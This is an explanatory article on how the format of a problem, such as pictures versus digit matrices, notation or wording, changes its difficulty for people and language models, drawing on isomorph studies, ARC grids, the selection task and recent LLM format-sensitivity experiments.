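# How input format affects comparisons of human and AI reasoning

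## When are two presentations the same problem?

Researchers who compare human and AI reasoning usually give both the same problems and compare the scores, but the two versions of a problem are rarely identical. People often work from pictures while models often get text, and this difference can make a problem easier or harder without changing its logic. The form in which a person or model receives a problem is its encoding, or input format. How much of a gap in scores reflects reasoning and how much reflects encoding depends on what the two encodings have in common and how they differ.

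The game of number scrabble makes a good test case. Two players take turns picking numbers from 1 to 9, no number can go twice, and whoever first holds three numbers that sum to 15 wins. Suppose Ann opens with 5 and Ben answers with 7. Ann takes 6, and Ben has to take 4, since 4, 5 and 6 make 15. Ann then takes 8. Now Ann can win with 2 (alongside 5 and 8) or with 1 (alongside 6 and 8), and Ben can block only one of them. Most readers will have had to do some sums to follow that. Here are the same numbers on a magic square:

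```
2 7 6
9 5 1
4 3 8
```

The rows, columns and diagonals each sum to 15, and they are the only trios of different numbers from 1 to 9 that do. Picking a number is therefore the same as marking a cell, and a winning trio is a complete line, so number scrabble is the same game as noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe). Ann took the centre and then the two right-hand corners, which gave her two ways to complete a line, a trap that many children learn to spot.

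Problems like these are isomorphs, meaning that their states, legal moves and goals match one to one although they look different. Zhang, Johnson and Wang (1998), in *Isomorphic Representations Lead to the Discovery of Different Forms*, work out the match in more detail and add a version of the game in colours. Every version has nine elements and eight winning trios. The number 5 belongs to four trios, each even number to three, and each remaining odd number to two, just as four lines run through the centre of the board, three through each corner and two through each side cell. In the colour version, the elements are big circles with small coloured circles inside, and a player wins by taking three big circles that share a colour. The big circle that corresponds to the centre contains four small circles, each corner's contains three and each side cell's contains two, so a player can judge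 a move by counting the small circles. On the board, a player can count lines. With only the numbers, a player has nothing to count and has to try 5 and 9 with every possible pair and check the sums to discover that 5 is the better pick.

Isomorphic presentations are one problem to a theorist who knows the mapping between them. Zhang and Norman (1994), in *Representations in Distributed Cognitive Tasks*, point out that isomorphs are different problems for the person doing the task, though that person may come to notice regularities across them. Isomorphs can lead to very different behaviour, which Zhang and Norman call the "representational effect". Their simplest illustration is that 73 × 27 is easier than LXXIII × XXVII.

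In *Processing Constraints and Problem Difficulty*, Kotovsky and Kushmerick (1991) work with isomorphs of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs. They note that isomorphs offer the same choices at each step and have the same shortest route to the goal. These features therefore can't explain why one isomorph is harder than another, so the cause must be what the solver has to do to take in the problem, keep it in mind and check each move.

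### Same information, different work

Larkin and Simon (1987), in *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, define two kinds of equivalence that make this question precise. Two encodings are informationally equivalent if a solver could reconstruct each in full from the other. They are computationally equivalent if, in addition, whatever follows easily and quickly from one also follows easily and quickly from the other. Waszek (2022), in *Informational equivalence but computational differences?*, traces the distinction to a 1970s dispute over whether the mind contains anything like images.

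Informational equivalence can fail. Simon's *On the Forms of Mental Representation* gives the example of the Necker cube, a line drawing of a cube that a viewer can see with either of two square faces in front. A viewer who sees the cube one way can redraw the figure from that interpretation, but the figure alone does not determine which face is in front.

Two presentations with the same information may still require different work. Simon gives the example of a rectangle ABCD, twice as long as it is high, with a line EF joining the midpoints of the long sides and a diagonal from A to C. The problem is to decide whether EF and AC cross inside the rectangle. A solver who has only sentences and the axioms of geometry must prove a theorem. A solver with coordinates can put A at (0, 0) and C at (2, 1), write the lines as x = 1 and y = x/2, and find the crossing at (1, 1/2). A solver with a drawing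 can see whether the lines cross. Simon judges that people find the proof hardest and the drawing easiest, and that most people who hear the problem in words will promptly picture it. This ranking applies to people, whereas an algebra program would solve the equations at once but could not use a drawing on paper.

Computational equivalence depends on the solver. For Larkin and Simon, efficiency depends on the data, the rules the solver has for recognising and using them, and how the solver's attention moves from one item to the next. They compare a list of sentences with a diagram, which they define as a structure that indexes information by its location in a plane. A solver has to search through a plain list for the facts an inference needs, which may be far apart, whereas in a diagram those facts are often in the same place or next to each other. Recognition also differs, because a curve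 or a sudden jump is obvious in plotted points but hard to find in a table of the same coordinates. Once the solver has found and recognised the relevant facts, inference itself seems to Larkin and Simon to depend much less on the form. On their account, much of the difference between informationally equivalent encodings therefore comes from decoding, the work a solver must do to recover a problem's objects and relations before reasoning about them.

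How hard an encoding is to decode also depends on what the solver has practised. Larkin and Simon observe that someone who reads Russian in Cyrillic letters and English in Roman letters will have great difficulty reading Russian in Roman letters, despite knowing both the language and the alphabet. Training can presumably remove the difficulty, but only if the reader learns new recognition rules for the new form. Whether two encodings are computationally equivalent therefore depends on the solver, and the answer may change as the solver learns.

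Differences in raw speed complicate comparisons between people and machines. Simon allows for them with a weaker definition, under which the amounts of computation may differ by a constant factor. His example is two IBM computers, the 709 and the 7090, which were alike in their logic but not in their hardware, so every operation took longer on the slower machine by the same factor. By that standard, it does not matter if a model does everything a thousand times faster than a person, but it does matter if the model needs little computation for digits and a lot for pictures while the reverse holds for the person.

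### How an ARC puzzle reaches people and models

That possibility arises with the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a collection of grid puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019. To allow fair comparisons between AI systems and humans, Chollet wanted the puzzles to rest only on knowledge close to what people are born with, such as the idea of an object, small numbers and basic geometry. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) describes the format. Each task has a few demonstrations, which are pairs of grids before and after a transformation, and then a test grid. Grids run from 1 × 1 to 30 × 30 cells, and each cell has one of ten colours. The solver has to infer the transformation rule from the demonstrations and apply it to the test grid.

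The *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide* from ARC Prize, which runs the ARC competitions, includes a small task with 2 × 2 grids. In one demonstration, a grid with one 1 and three 0s becomes a grid of four 1s. Two more demonstrations do the same with a 4 and a 6. The test grid is `[[0, 0], [0, 8]]`, and the answer is `[[8, 8], [8, 8]]`. Someone viewing the task on a screen would see one coloured square spread to fill the grid. The pairing of colours with numbers is arbitrary, and an answer counts only if its size, colours and positions are all correct.

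People normally see each grid as coloured squares, and the participants whose answers Beger and colleagues analyse drew their solutions with an editing tool. Nearly all evaluations of models instead supply each grid as a matrix of the digits 0 to 9, and the model writes another matrix in reply. People and models therefore differ in how they answer as well as in what they are given.

A program with a key that pairs ten colours with ten digits can turn the picture into the matrix and back without loss, so the two encodings are informationally equivalent. But digits have numerical relations that colours lack, such as 7 being greater than 4 and 4 + 4 making 8. ARC's digits are meant only as labels, but a solver can still sort or add them. Colours can also cause problems, because some look alike and a colour-blind person may not be able to tell two of them apart.

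### Tokens, rows and patches

A language model does not receive even the matrix as a two-dimensional object. Software first cuts the text into tokens, units that may be a word fragment, a digit or a group of digits, and the model processes these as one long sequence. Whoever runs the test therefore has to write the grid as a single line of text, usually row by row. This step is serialisation. Take a grid five cells wide:

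```
0 0 3 0 0
0 0 3 0 0
0 0 3 0 0
```

A person looking at a grid 5 cells wide and 3 high sees a vertical bar of 3s. Written out row by row, the same grid becomes 0 0 3 0 0 0 0 3 0 0 0 0 3 0 0, with the 3s at places 3, 8 and 13. The 3s in a horizontal bar would be side by side. In a grid w cells wide, the cell in row r and column c lands at place (r − 1)w + c, so its neighbour on the right comes one place later and its neighbour below comes w places later. Commas and brackets add to the distance if it is measured in tokens. The distance also depends on the grid's width, so the cell directly below can be 5 places later in a task's input and 30 places later in its output.

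Tokens can cut across the layout too. If the digits have no separators and the software groups them in threes, the bar becomes 003, 000, 030, 000, 300, and its three identical cells end up in three different tokens. Separators between the digits usually prevent this.

A language model can still find a vertical bar in a grid written as text. Current models use a mechanism called attention, which can relate any two tokens however far apart they are, and brackets or line breaks show where each row ends. But the model has to work out which cells share a column, while a person looking at the picture can see it.

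People run into the same asymmetry when they remember a grid as rows. In *The Sciences of the Artificial*, Simon (1996) imagines someone who has memorised the square 4 9 2 / 3 5 7 / 8 1 6, which is the number scrabble square after a quarter turn. He expects them to say easily what is to the right of 3, to take longer to say what is below 5, and to take longest to say what is diagonally above and to the right of 3. If they remembered the square as a picture, all three answers should be about equally quick. With three remembered lists, the number to the right would be the next item, but finding the number below would require matching two lists item by item.

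Models that accept images avoid serialised digits, but they still have to decode the picture. They typically cut it into small square patches, often 14 or 16 pixels on a side, and convert each patch into a list of numbers that they handle much like a token. Patch edges may not line up with cell edges. If a 30 × 30 grid fills a picture 900 pixels wide, each cell is 30 pixels wide, and many 16-pixel patches will straddle two or four cells. A person and a model given the same image file share a modality (a channel of input such as text or image), but they may not face the same amount of work.

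### What a gap in scores can mean

A score depends on the solver, the problem and the encoding. Suppose people solve 80 per cent of a set of puzzles as pictures, and a model solves 60 per cent of them as digit matrices. Given the digits, people might still solve 80 per cent and keep their 20-point lead, or they might solve only 40 per cent and trail the model by 20 points. The original scores alone are not enough to tell which. Encoding is therefore a confound, a factor that differs between the groups and could itself produce the difference in their scores.

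The arithmetic makes the trouble plain:

people on pictures − model on digits = (people on pictures − people on digits) + (people on digits − model on digits)

The gap on the left is the effect of format on people plus the difference between people and the model on digits, and the evaluator knows only the total. Testing more puzzles or more participants would make the total more precise but wouldn't separate the two parts. To begin separating them, the evaluator needs a score for either people on digits or the model on pictures. These two scores may give different splits, because changing the format can lower one kind of solver's score more than the other's.

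Evaluators usually want to know about more than these scores. Beger and colleagues borrow a distinction from cognitive science between performance, the behaviour a test records, such as a score, and competence, the ability the test is meant to measure. A competent solver may grasp the rule of an ARC task but miscount one row of the answer and get no credit. A solver can also reach the right grid through an accident of the digit codes, without grasping the shapes.

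Whether decoding counts as part of the competence depends on the claim being made. If the claim is about how well a system works with spreadsheets, finding columns in rows of digits is part of the competence. But Chollet designed ARC to measure the ability to form an abstract rule from a few examples, and in the usual set-up the model has to find the columns first, while people do not.

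## How much does presentation change difficulty for people?

One term in the sum above, people's performance on pictures minus their performance on digits, involves only people. Psychologists have measured similar differences for decades, mostly with other puzzles, and have found anything from no detectable effect to a sixteenfold difference in solution time.

Changing only a puzzle's story may not make it harder or easier. In the missionaries and cannibals puzzle, three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a small boat, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. When researchers replaced the characters with elves and men and changed nothing else, they found no measurable change in how long people took or which moves they made. Larger effects appear when the new version also changes what people have to picture or remember.

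### Monsters and globes

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and three disks of different sizes. The solver moves one disk at a time, may take only the top disk from a stack, and may not put a larger disk on a smaller one. Hayes and Simon (1977), in *Psychological Differences Among Problem Isomorphs*, compared versions of this puzzle that involve a small, a medium and a large monster and three globes in the same sizes.

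In both versions, the goal is for every monster to end up with a globe of its own size. In the Move version, the monsters pass globes to one another. A monster with two globes may pass on only the larger, and no globe may go to a monster who already holds a larger one. In the Change version, each monster keeps a single globe and changes its size. If two monsters hold globes of the same size, only the larger monster may change its globe, and no monster may change its globe to the size of a larger monster's globe.

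The match between the versions is easy to miss. In the Move version, the globes act as the disks and the monsters as the pegs. In the Change version, the monsters act as the disks, and the three possible globe sizes act as the pegs. Here is the same position in both, two steps from the end:

| | Move version | Change version |
|---|---|---|
| Position | The small monster holds the small and medium globes, the medium monster holds the large globe, and the large monster holds nothing. | The small and medium monsters each hold a small globe, and the large monster holds a medium globe. |
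| Obstacle | The medium globe can't go to the medium monster, who holds a larger globe. | The medium monster can't make its globe medium, because a larger monster has a medium globe. |
| First step | The large globe goes to the large monster. | The large monster makes its globe large. |
| Second step | The medium globe goes to the medium monster. | The medium monster makes its globe medium. |

Hayes and Simon found that people took about twice as long on Change problems as on Move problems. In *Why Are Some Problems Hard?* (1985), Kotovsky, Hayes and Simon compared more versions. People took an average of 29.39 minutes on the hardest version, about 16 times as long as the 1.83 minutes they took on the easiest, which was the ordinary puzzle with disks and pegs.

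The ratio of 16 compares two groups of people, so it can include differences between the groups as well as between the versions of the puzzle. Lewis and Spoor (1993), in *Thinking With a Mouse*, credit the half-hour average for the Change problem to the 1977 study and report that a control group in the 1985 study took only 14 minutes. In their own experiment, six students who solved it with pencil and paper took 42 minutes. Lewis and Spoor suspect that the groups differed in ability or background. The effect is still clearly large, since the ordinary puzzle takes under two minutes and even the 14-minute average gives a ratio of at least seven.

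### Why the Change version takes so long

Kotovsky and Kushmerick explain the difference by how much a solver has to keep in mind. In one of the earlier experiments, people were briefly shown single moves and judged whether each was legal. The more objects they had to picture, the longer they took. In the Move version, they compared two globes quickly when the same monster held both, but more slowly when different monsters held them, presumably because they had to remember one size while looking at the other. In the Change version, they had to imagine a globe at its new size before comparing it with anything, so a single move always involved one more imagined object.

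These delays are too short to account directly for the extra minutes. Kotovsky and Kushmerick link the delays to the extra time through planning. Solvers typically begin with a long phase of slow moves that leaves them as far from the goal as when they started, then move quickly to the solution in the last minute or so. This final phase takes about the same time in every version, so nearly all the difference in difficulty comes from the first phase.

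In the final dash, people plan moves in pairs like the one in the table, where the solver has to clear an obstacle before making the move they want. Their timing fits this. They pause for a long time and make one quick move, then pause for a long time again and make two quick moves. The earlier phase has no such pattern. Even when a pair of moves was needed just before the final dash, people made the right pair no more often than they would by chance.

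Kotovsky and Kushmerick built a computer model to show how memory could produce the two phases. Its working memory holds about five items, including the rule in use, the objects and places the solver is picturing, and any intermediate goals. The rule about what a monster may give away or change takes up three items in the Move version and four in the Change version. The rule about where a globe may go, or what size it may become, takes up four items in Move and five in Change. When the load reaches five, each item has an even chance of being lost, and beyond five the chance rises steeply. A single Change rule can therefore fill the memory of someone still learning the rules, leaving no room for a plan. Each time the model breaks a rule, it has some chance of learning that rule well enough to store it as one item, which frees enough room to plan two moves.

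The model offers a plausible mechanism but doesn't independently test the theory. Kotovsky and Kushmerick chose the limit of five to fit their data, and they based each rule's load mainly on its wording, with some support from how long people took to learn it. They also acknowledge a rival explanation from psychologist John Anderson, that people could plan from the start but pick whichever move seems to bring them closer to the goal because it takes less effort.

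Lewis and Spoor suggest another explanation, that people expect an object to keep its size when it moves, and a globe that changes size on the spot breaks that expectation. On their view, people can remember the current position but struggle to imagine what each action would do to it. In their experiment, 20 students clicked on monsters and globes on a computer screen and six used pencil and paper. Using the screen roughly halved the time for the Change problem, but the ordinary Tower of Hanoi took longer on screen than on paper. Students with paper averaged 10.5 moves on that puzzle, close to the minimum of seven, while those with the screen averaged over 40. Clicking was so easy that people tried things out, which seems to have helped only when the moves were hard to imagine.

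The exact size of the benefit is uncertain because the paper group had six people, who also had to think aloud. In the 1985 study, by contrast, participants who could use valves to inflate and deflate balloons on physical monsters took 19 minutes, compared with 14 for the control group. A visible model of the problem may help little if each move takes a lot of effort.

Lewis and Spoor also point out a difference between the versions. If a solver ignores the rules, three disks can sit on three pegs in 60 arrangements, because the order within a stack matters, while three monsters with three possible globe sizes have only 27. The tower's rules fix the order in each stack, so it also has 27 legal positions, but a beginner might imagine arrangements that the rules forbid. This difference can't explain why the Change version is harder, because the easier puzzle has more arrangements.

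Gunzelmann and Blessing (2000), in *Why Are Some Problems Easy?*, gave 37 people 12 problems in each of three versions of the same puzzle: the ordinary tower, Monster Move and one about stripping paint. Monster Move was the hardest and the tower the easiest. Practice on one version made people faster on the others, except on the tower, which was probably too easy to leave much room for improvement. Yet only two of the 37 could accurately describe what the versions had in common. Researchers who test the same people on two formats therefore have to allow for practice, even if the participants see no connection.

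### Rules that objects enforce

Zhang and Norman tested the role of memory more directly by building some of the rules into the objects. In their versions, a waitress has to rearrange three items of different sizes, one at a time. She may move only the largest item in a place, and only to a place where it will be the largest.

With oranges on plates, players had to remember all these rules. With rings on poles, they could take off only the top ring, so the poles enforced the rule about leaving. With full cups of coffee in stacks, the cups also enforced the rule about arriving, because a small cup on top of a larger one would make the coffee spill. (This relies on manners as well as physics, since a player could spill the coffee but knew that a waitress shouldn't.)

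Eighteen students played all three games in varying orders. Before each game, they had to recite twice, without a mistake, the rules they needed to remember. They took longest with the oranges, less time with the rings and the least with the coffee cups, though only the difference between the oranges and the coffee cups was statistically reliable. Players broke only the rules they had to remember, never a rule that the objects enforced.

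The coffee cups may also have given players a hint. The puzzle becomes very easy once the smallest item is in its final place, and players put the smallest item there first in 16 of the 18 coffee games, but in only 11 of the orange games and 10 of the ring games. Zhang and Norman suggest that the cups prompted this strategy, because a small cup so obviously has to go underneath. If so, the objects saved players some remembering and also showed them part of the solution. (Their paper also mentions a tenfold difference in solution time, but that is between games with different sets of rules, so it isn't an effect of presentation.)

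In another experiment, Zhang and Norman gave 36 students versions of the puzzle in which size, colour or position represented the disks and the pegs. People were faster and made fewer errors when position represented either the disks or the pegs. The researchers also expected people to do worse when the disks were represented by colour rather than size, because players could see which object was larger but had to memorise an arbitrary colour order (red above green above yellow). People did do worse with colour on average, but the difference wasn't reliable. An order of three colours may be too easy to learn for this to matter.

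Pictures can help with less artificial problems too. In two experiments by Carroll and colleagues, 81 people either laid out an office or scheduled the stages of a manufacturing process, two design problems with the same structure. Those who laid out the office did better and finished sooner. When the researchers gave both groups a graphic representation, the difference shrank. The office problem was presumably easier in part because people could already picture it.

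### When a new story changes the question

The best-known effect of presentation on human reasoning comes from the selection task, which the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. In one version, participants see four cards showing A, K, 4 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The rule is that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. Participants must decide which cards they need to turn over to find out whether the rule is true.

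The answer is A and 7. An odd number behind the A would break the rule, and so would a vowel behind the 7. Nothing behind the K or the 4 could break it, because the rule allows consonants to have any number. InThinking, a teaching site, reports that on average fewer than 10 per cent of Wason's participants chose the right cards, and that they made the same mistakes even after training. Wason's explanation was that people tend to pick the cards the rule mentions, here A and 4.

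Griggs and Cox (1982) asked people to imagine they were police officers looking for underage drinkers in a bar. In the version in Psychology in Action's *Psychology Classics*, the cards show BEER, COKE, 19 and 35, and anyone who drinks alcohol must be at least 21. The officer needs to check the age of the beer drinker and the drink of the 19-year-old. According to the magazine Nautilus, 75 per cent of participants got this right.

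Griggs and Cox proposed that the drinking-age story helps because it reminds people of cases where someone broke the rule. But familiar content can't be the whole explanation. Kroger, Cheng and Holyoak (1993) report that Cheng and Holyoak had already found an improvement with a rule that had no familiar content, which was only that anyone who wants to take action A must first meet some condition. Their theory is that people have a general grasp of permission. On this account, people choose the right two cards because they know that someone who takes the action must have met the condition, and that someone who hasn't met it must not take the action. They don't choose the other two because they also know that the rule requires nothing of someone who doesn't take the action, and that someone who has met the condition is free to take it or not.

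However, a permission rule may change the task itself. The vowel rule describes the cards, so a vowel with an odd number on the back would show that it is false. The drinking rule limits what people may do, and it remains in force even when a 19-year-old breaks it by drinking a beer. Participants given the vowel rule therefore have to test whether a claim is true, while those given the drinking rule take it for granted and look for people breaking it.

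People may also understand the word "if" differently in the two cases. Someone could take the rule about vowels to mean that vowels and even numbers always go together, and then the 4 would be worth turning over. But hardly anyone would take the drinking rule to mean that everybody over 21 has to drink beer. Stenning and van Lambalgen (2001), in *Semantics as a Foundation for Psychology*, argue that existing accounts of the selection task do not adequately explain how participants understand its key expressions. In their review of the task, Valiña and Martín ask whether researchers have been using different versions of one task or different tasks, and note that some versions differ greatly from the original in ways the experiments did not take into account.

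The story may still have an effect of its own. Khemlani (2018), in *50 years of the selection task*, describes Ragni, Kola and Johnson-Laird's meta-analysis of 228 experiments. They theorize that intuition leads people to choose cards that match the rule, while deliberation leads them to choose cards that might provide a counterexample. Setting the task in a bar could make the counterexample, a teenager with a beer, much easier to think of. But the jump from under 10 to 75 per cent is a poor estimate of the effect of changing the encoding, because the kind of rule changed along with the story and the two percentages come from different studies.

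### Percentages and counts

Probability problems allow a cleaner comparison, because simple arithmetic converts one version into the other. A standard example is breast cancer screening. One per cent of the women screened have the disease. Of the women who have it, 80 per cent test positive, and of those who don't, 9.6 per cent test positive. If a woman tests positive, how likely is she to have breast cancer?

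The solver needs Bayes' rule, which divides the share of women who have the disease and test positive by the share of all women who test positive:

(0.01 × 0.8) / (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.096) = 0.008 / 0.103 ≈ 0.078

So the chance is a little under 8 per cent. The same problem can be stated in natural frequencies, which are the counts someone would get by following a group of people. Out of 1,000 women, 10 have breast cancer, and 8 of those 10 test positive. Of the 990 who don't have it, 95 test positive. In total, 8 + 95 = 103 women test positive, and 8 of them have the disease, so the chance is again 8/103, or about 7.8 per cent.

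Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, compared these formats across 15 problems with 60 students in Salzburg. The students reasoned correctly in 16 per cent of cases with probabilities and 46 per cent with natural frequencies. McDowell and Jacobs (2017), in *Meta-Analysis of the Effect of Natural Frequencies on Bayesian Reasoning*, combined 226 estimates from 35 articles and found lower averages of about 4 per cent with probabilities and 24 per cent with natural frequencies. Natural frequencies therefore help, but about three quarters of people still fail with them.

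Gigerenzer and Hoffrage argue that counts help because human minds are suited to information in the form in which people encounter it, and for most of history people learned about risks by seeing cases one after another. Other psychologists think counts help because they make it clear which groups contain which. The 8 women are visibly part of the 103, while "80 per cent" and "9.6 per cent" are shares of different groups that a reader can easily mix up. McDowell and Jacobs found that visual aids improved performance with both probabilities and counts. So did shorter versions of the problem that give the combined figures directly, for example that 0.8 per cent of all women have the disease and test positive. These results fit the second explanation well, though they don't refute the first.

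In the shorter versions, whoever writes "8 of those 10" and "95 of the 990" has already multiplied the percentages by the size of each group, so the solver only has to add and divide. Apart from rounding and the choice of 1,000 women, the two formats contain the same information. Having less to calculate is a good reason for a doctor to use counts when explaining a test result to patients. A researcher who wants to know whether people can apply Bayes' rule has to decide whether the multiplication is part of the skill.

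### ARC grids as digits

The test most relevant to current comparisons with AI would have people solve ARC puzzles from the digits that models usually receive. In *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) state that serialised puzzles are far harder for people than the same puzzles shown as pictures. They illustrate this with one puzzle printed both ways. The example is convincing, but the comparison also needs the share of puzzles that people would solve from digits, which one example can't provide.

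The older experiments give some reason to expect a large drop. Zhang and Norman's students did best when position carried the information, and serialisation turns positions into places in a list. A solver who has to work out which digits share a column also has less memory free for the rule of the puzzle, much like someone still learning the Change rules. Here is a small grid before and after a transformation, written as two strings:

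```
0 7 0 0 0 7 7 0 0 7 0 0 0 0 0 0
0 0 7 0 0 7 7 0 0 0 7 0 0 0 0 0
```

Two of the 7s have moved one place to the right and the other two have stayed where they were, which doesn't suggest an obvious rule. Here are the same digits in rows of four:

```
0 7 0 0        0 0 7 0
0 7 7 0        0 7 7 0
0 7 0 0        0 0 7 0
0 0 0 0        0 0 0 0
```

A small shape and its mirror image are much easier to see when the digits are laid out in rows than in a single string, even without colours. A score for "people on digits" would therefore depend on the layout. Neat rows would preserve most of the benefit of position and remove only the colours, whereas a single string would remove both.

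The difficulty would also depend on what people were allowed to do with the digits. Anyone with a pencil who knows the grid's width can copy a string of 16 digits into rows within a minute and then solve the puzzle by eye. The largest ARC grids have 900 cells, so a timed test on those would partly measure how fast people can copy.

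## How much do wording and notation change difficulty for language models?

The Change version of the Tower of Hanoi is hard for people largely because they can keep only a few items in mind. A language model has its whole prompt available at every step, so the same formats are not necessarily hard for it. Researchers have still measured large effects of format on models, some from changes that a person would barely notice. These effects often shrink when a model can write out its working before it answers.

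### Colons, capitals and believable conclusions

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed only details such as the punctuation, spacing and capital letters around each question in 53 tasks. In one task, the small open model LLaMA-2-7B sorted short passages by the kind of stereotype they contained. It was right 4 per cent of the time when the prompt had the labels "passage:" and "answer:", and 83 per cent of the time when the same labels had no colons.

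Most effects were much smaller. Sclar and colleagues found a median difference of 7.5 percentage points between the best and worst of ten formats. They tested GPT-3.5 with 320 formats and found a median difference of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56. A format that suited one model did not necessarily suit another. When either LLaMA-2-13B or the larger LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points in one format, changing the format gave the other model a lead of at least two points about 14 per cent of the time.

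Changing what a problem is about can also change a model's answers. In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) gave people and models the same syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion. In a typical example, all students read, some people who read also write essays, and therefore some students write essays. Another argument has the same form but concludes that some students are professors. Neither conclusion follows, because the readers who write essays or are professors might not include any students, but people are much more likely to accept the first. The models had a similar bias, and all of them, like the people, were more accurate when the believable answer was also the logical one.

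Lampinen and colleagues also used the selection task, and told both the people and the models to pick exactly two cards. Realistic rules clearly helped the people and three of the five models. The other two models also did better with realistic rules, but the difference was less clear. The models generally did better than the people, who as a group did not reliably beat chance.

Content effects were still a problem in 2026, when the SemEval-2026 Task 11 competition had systems judge syllogisms and penalised them for favouring believable conclusions. According to *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026), the score was accuracy divided by 1 + ln(1 + CE), where CE is the size of the content effect, so only a system with no content effect kept its full accuracy. Another entry, *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), substantially reduced the effect by rewriting each argument as its bare structure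 and having a fixed program decide whether it was valid. This improves the system, but because the program makes the decision, it doesn't show that a model can ignore the content by itself.

### Circuits in 15 notations

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Schema via Language Representation as the Next Frontier for LLM Intelligence*, gave models puzzles about logic circuits. Each circuit takes five or six inputs, each of them 0 or 1, and passes them through 12 to 16 gates. An OR gate, for example, produces a 1 if any of its inputs is a 1. The model has to work out how many of the circuit's outputs would change if one particular input flipped. Yang and colleagues wrote each puzzle in 15 notations, and these are the results for seven of them:

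| Notation | Qwen3-32B (% correct) | GPT-5-chat (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Boolean expression | 100 | 100 |
| Nested tree | 93.8 | 92.5 |
| Netlist | 92.5 | 100 |
| Plain English | 88.8 | 100 |
| Dataflow | 45.0 | 85.4 |
| Petri net | 13.8 | 20.8 |
| Signal trace | 12.5 | 20.4 |

Some notations leave the solver less to do. In one of the printed puzzles, input 3 flips. The netlist, a list of gates in the style that hardware designers use, has one entry for gate 7 (NOT input 3), another for gate 10 (input 3 OR gate 7) and a third for gate 12, an output that combines gate 10 with two other signals. In the Boolean version, the formula for gate 12 begins like this:

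```
¬((IN_3 ∨ ¬IN_3) ∨ ...
```

Input 3 is always either on or off, so the inner bracket is always 1 and the output is always 0, whether or not the input flips. A solver can see this almost immediately. The Boolean version also omits four of the circuit's 16 gates because they don't feed either output. Like the natural frequencies in the breast cancer problem, it includes the results of work that solvers of other versions must do themselves.

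The signal trace has the opposite problem. It prints steps such as OR(101) → 1 without showing which signals the three digits came from, so nobody could use it to work out what flipping an input would do. Other notations are ambiguous. One uses N for NOT, NAND and NOR gates alike, and another includes the double negative NOT(¬IN_5). Yang and colleagues describe all 15 versions as equivalent, but several aren't, so the full range from 12.5 to 100 per cent overstates the effect of notation.

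Comparing the netlist with the dataflow notation, which lays the circuit out as a pipeline, is fairer because both name every gate with its type and inputs. Qwen3-32B scored 92.5 per cent on the netlist and 45 per cent on the dataflow version, while GPT-5-chat scored 100 and 85.4 per cent. The effect is still large, at least for the weaker model.

Yang and colleagues did not let models run code and did not vary the reasoning budget (the number of tokens a model may write before it answers). But both models wrote more than 1,000 tokens per puzzle on average in every notation, so writing out their work was not enough to close the gap.

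### Invented words for relatives

*The Concrete-Arbitrary Gap* (Pashby, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that a reasoning budget can close a gap. Pashby generated 500 family puzzles and wrote each in two ways. In one puzzle, the English version states that Julia is female, that Ben is a parent of Eric and that Julia and Ben are siblings, and asks how Julia is related to Eric. The other version defines invented words, with nuk(x,y) meaning that x is a parent of y and wug(x,y) meaning that x and y are siblings. It then gives the facts as nuk(Ben,Eric) and wug(Julia,Ben). The answer to both versions is "aunt."

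| Model | English words (% correct) | Invented words (% correct) | Gap in points | Gap with a 512-token budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.6 | 29.0 | 35.6 | −1.2 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 96.8 | 70.2 | 26.6 | 1.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 98.2 | 86.2 | 12.0 | −0.2 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 98.4 | 93.0 | 5.4 | 1.4 |

The first three columns of scores come from models that answered without visible working. With a budget of 512 tokens for reasoning, every gap nearly vanished, in the three smaller models mainly because they did much better on the invented words. With only 32 tokens, all four models did worse on the invented words than with the reasoning channel off, perhaps because they had to stop partway through their working.

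One puzzle illustrates what goes wrong when models answer without writing out their working. Adam and Kevin are married, Iris is Kevin's parent, and the question is how Adam is related to Iris. All four models answered "son-in-law" when the facts were in English. When the facts were in invented words, three answered "husband", which is how Adam is related to Kevin, and the fourth answered "brother-in-law".

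The two versions differ in more than vocabulary. The invented version is longer because it needs definitions, and it sometimes lists the facts in a different order. The gap for Qwen3.8-Max comes almost entirely from puzzles about great-aunts and great-uncles. Without those puzzles, the gap is 1.4 points, which could easily be chance.

Pashby also found that the form of the answer matters. In a harder set of puzzles, again with reasoning switched off, Gemma 4 31B had a gap of 35.6 points when it had to come up with the English word for the relationship. The gap was 4 points when the prompt listed the 15 possible words, and 0.4 when the model could answer with a letter that stood for one of them. Some of the difficulty may therefore come from translating the invented words back into an English answer. With the list, however, Qwen3.8-27B did almost 10 points better on the invented words than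 on the English ones.

### Stories and equations

Running code is another way to take work off a model, but it doesn't reliably close gaps between wordings. Nath, Graf and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Robustness under Executable Reasoning Constraints in Large Language Models*, tested five models on 85 algebra problems. One story has George ride out of town on a bus at 20 miles per hour and walk back at 3 miles per hour, and asks how far he went if the whole trip took six hours. The symbolic version is:

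x(1/20 + 1/3) = 6

A third version puts the equation into words, starting with "some number" and multiplying it by a sum of fractions.

The symbolic version gives the solver the equation and removes an ambiguity in the story. The solution, x = 360/23, or about 15.7 miles, is the one-way distance. Someone who reads "how far did he go" as a question about the whole trip would reasonably answer 31.3 miles. A model that solves the equation but gets the story problem wrong may therefore have reasoned correctly about a different question.

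When the models had to answer without writing out any working, their accuracy varied between versions, though the average differences were modest. Nath and colleagues then had the models write Python code, which a computer ran. This narrowed the gap between the best and worst versions for some models but not all, and it widened the gap for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Overall, using code changed accuracy only slightly on each of the three versions.

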